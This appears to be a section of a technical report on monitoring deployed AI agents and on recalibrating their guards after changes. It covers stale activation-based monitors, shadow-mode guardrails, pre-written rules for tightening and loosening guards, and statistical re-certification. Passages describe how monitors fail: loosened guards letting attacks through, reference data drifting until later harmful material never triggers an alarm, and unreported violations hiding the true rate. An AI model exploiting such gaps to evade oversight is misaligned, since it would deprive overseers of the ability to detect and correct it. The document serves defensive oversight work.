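A monitor can also become outdated when the agent changes. Naagarajan and Streif built a reference from the internal activations of an agent's successful runs and scored new runs by their distance from it. They then changed only the agent's sampling temperature, from 0 to 0.7. On 150 runs of the changed agent, the monitor's AUROC was 0.793 with the old reference and 0.814 with a new one, compared with 0.818 for the original agent.

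This is weak evidence that stale data do much harm. Only 41 of the 150 runs were successful, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The difference between the two figures for the changed agent is probably more precise, because both come from the same runs. The recalibrated figure may also be too high, because it seems to come from scoring successful runs against a reference that included them. Elsewhere in the study, that procedure raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.842.

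AUROC also can't show whether a frozen threshold still gives the same error rates. A developer who updates the model should recheck both rates at the threshold in use, even if the guard ranks actions as well as before.

### How developers have changed deployed systems

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back a system.

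*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Uber that compares customers' requests with written descriptions of what an agent may and may not do. Uber first ran the guard in shadow mode, in which it judged live requests without blocking any. When legitimate requests fell outside the description, the team added them to the list of permitted requests. The list of forbidden requests also grows as new attacks appear.

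Shadow mode is a good way to measure false positives because the guard's wrong decisions don't affect the user. But the agent lacks that guard's protection in the meantime, and the team can't see how the agent would replan after a block. Adding every new legitimate request to the permitted list loosens the guard, so the team has to check that attacks don't get through under the new descriptions.

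The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the EU's AI Act both call for monitoring after deployment, but leave developers to decide how many tasks to label and which violation rate should trigger a change. The framework, which is voluntary, also calls for plans for incidents and changes, and clear responsibility for switching off a system that doesn't behave as intended. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and organisations that use such a system will have to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

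Banks keep inventories of their statistical models that record the validation and monitoring status of each. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that periodic updates to such an inventory are too slow for agents, because an outside provider can replace an agent's underlying model between reviews. They propose changing an agent's status automatically after a drift alarm, a failure in another agent it depends on, or a new version of its model.

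### A rule for moving the operating point

A developer can combine these elements in a rule written before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away an alarm.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Needed before loosening again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequential test on labelled tasks raises an alarm | switch to the fallback | a new calibration set that passes | tightening is automatic, a safety reviewer approves loosening |
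| A severe violation | switch to the fallback or pause the agent | the cause, a fix and a new calibration set | the engineer on duty tightens, a safety reviewer approves loosening |
| A new model, prompt, tool or permission | keep the old version or use the fallback | a new calibration set for the changed agent | a safety reviewer |
| A drift alarm without labels | label extra random tasks, keep the operating point | not applicable | the engineer on duty |

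The fallback should be a stricter configuration that the developer has already certified, so that switching to it doesn't require new data. In the first invented example, configuration A could be the fallback for C. Because A completes far fewer tasks, the developer has good reason to limit false alarms and, where possible, to apply the fallback only to the affected task types. If the model changes, the old certificate no longer covers the fallback either. The safest choice is then to keep the old model version running, or to pause the agent if the provider has withdrawn that version.

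The new calibration set has to be a random sample of tasks that arrived after the alarm. The tasks that set off the alarm are unsuitable because they were selected for their bad results, and the next sample would probably look better even if the developer changed nothing.

The person who can loosen the guard should not be the person who can tighten it. If the guard is wrongly tightened, the agent usually completes fewer tasks, which the developer can see and soon correct, but wrongly loosening it may cause harm that nobody notices for weeks. The person who approves loosening should therefore not be judged by how many tasks the agent completes. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend keeping all alerts in the audit trail, because a company could use a good monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

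Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar loop on 100 simulated episodes of drift. After each alarm they labelled 300 recent items to update a small correction layer on top of the classifier, and another 300 to decide whether to accept the update. An update passed if the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items blocked were each no more than 5 points worse than before the drift. If it failed, they labelled more training items, up to a total of 1,500 labels. An update passed in 79 episodes, and the median number of labels used across all 100 episodes was 600. In the other 21, the next step would have been to retrain the classifier itself, but Sandoval and Topcu did that only once, on an episode from a second experiment with more labels.

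The 79 are less impressive than they seem, because only 44 of the accepted updates caught a larger share of harmful items than the version they replaced, and 8 caught a smaller share. In many episodes, the drift apparently hadn't worsened the old version's performance enough to put it outside the 5-point tolerance.

### Why each change uses up data

Sandoval and Topcu's acceptance test also shows the danger of reusing data. Fifteen of the 79 updates passed only after an earlier attempt had failed on the same 300 items. The standard error on the share of harmful items caught was 3 to 7 points, so some of the later attempts may have passed by luck. The test can also reject an update that should pass. In the episode that went on to retraining, the corrected classifier failed on 300 items but passed on a larger set of 2,820.

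Even with a fresh calibration set each time, the risk of a wrong certificate adds up. If a developer re-certifies an agent ten times at δ = 5%, the chance of at least one wrong certificate can reach 40%. To keep the total at 5% over any number of changes, the developer can allow the j-th one an error probability of

δ_j = 6δ / (π² · j²)

where π is the usual 3.14. These probabilities add up to δ, and CSA uses the same series when it restarts its bets. The cost is modest. With a limit of 5% and no violations in the sample, the first certificate requires 69 tasks, the second 96 and the tenth 158.

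Updating the reference data can also cause the monitor to miss harmful material. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which one kind of harmful material followed another, and after each repair they added that material to the monitor's reference data for normal traffic. In two of the sequences, a later kind never set off an alarm. By then, harmful material made up 43% and 54% of the reference data. A developer should therefore keep the unchanged reference data from the original release alongside the updated version.

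### Late and missing labels

Sequential tests and self-adjusting thresholds assume that the developer eventually learns what happened in each sampled task. But a deleted file may go unnoticed for a month, and some sessions are too private to inspect.

Delayed labels mainly postpone the detection of a change. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks a day, its violation rate jumps from 4% to 10%, and labels take a week. About 420 extra violations will occur before the developer sees the first label from after the jump. If 50 labels then arrive each day, the betting test needs about three more days to raise an alarm, assuming it had restarted just before the jump.

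Missing labels can make the result wrong, however long the developer waits. If users report only half of the violations and the self-adjusting rule counts every unreported task as clean, it will hold the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is about 10%. Its mathematical guarantee still holds, but only for the reported rate.

With a random sample, the developer can at least calculate how much the unlabelled tasks could change the violation rate. Suppose 20 of 500 sampled tasks contain a violation and another 25 can't be labelled. The violation rate in the sample is 4% if all 25 were safe and 9% if all 25 contained violations. Dropping the 25 gives 4.2%, which is a fair estimate only if they resemble the labelled tasks. They may well not, since a task whose log is incomplete because the agent crashed or deleted something is more likely than most to contain a violation.
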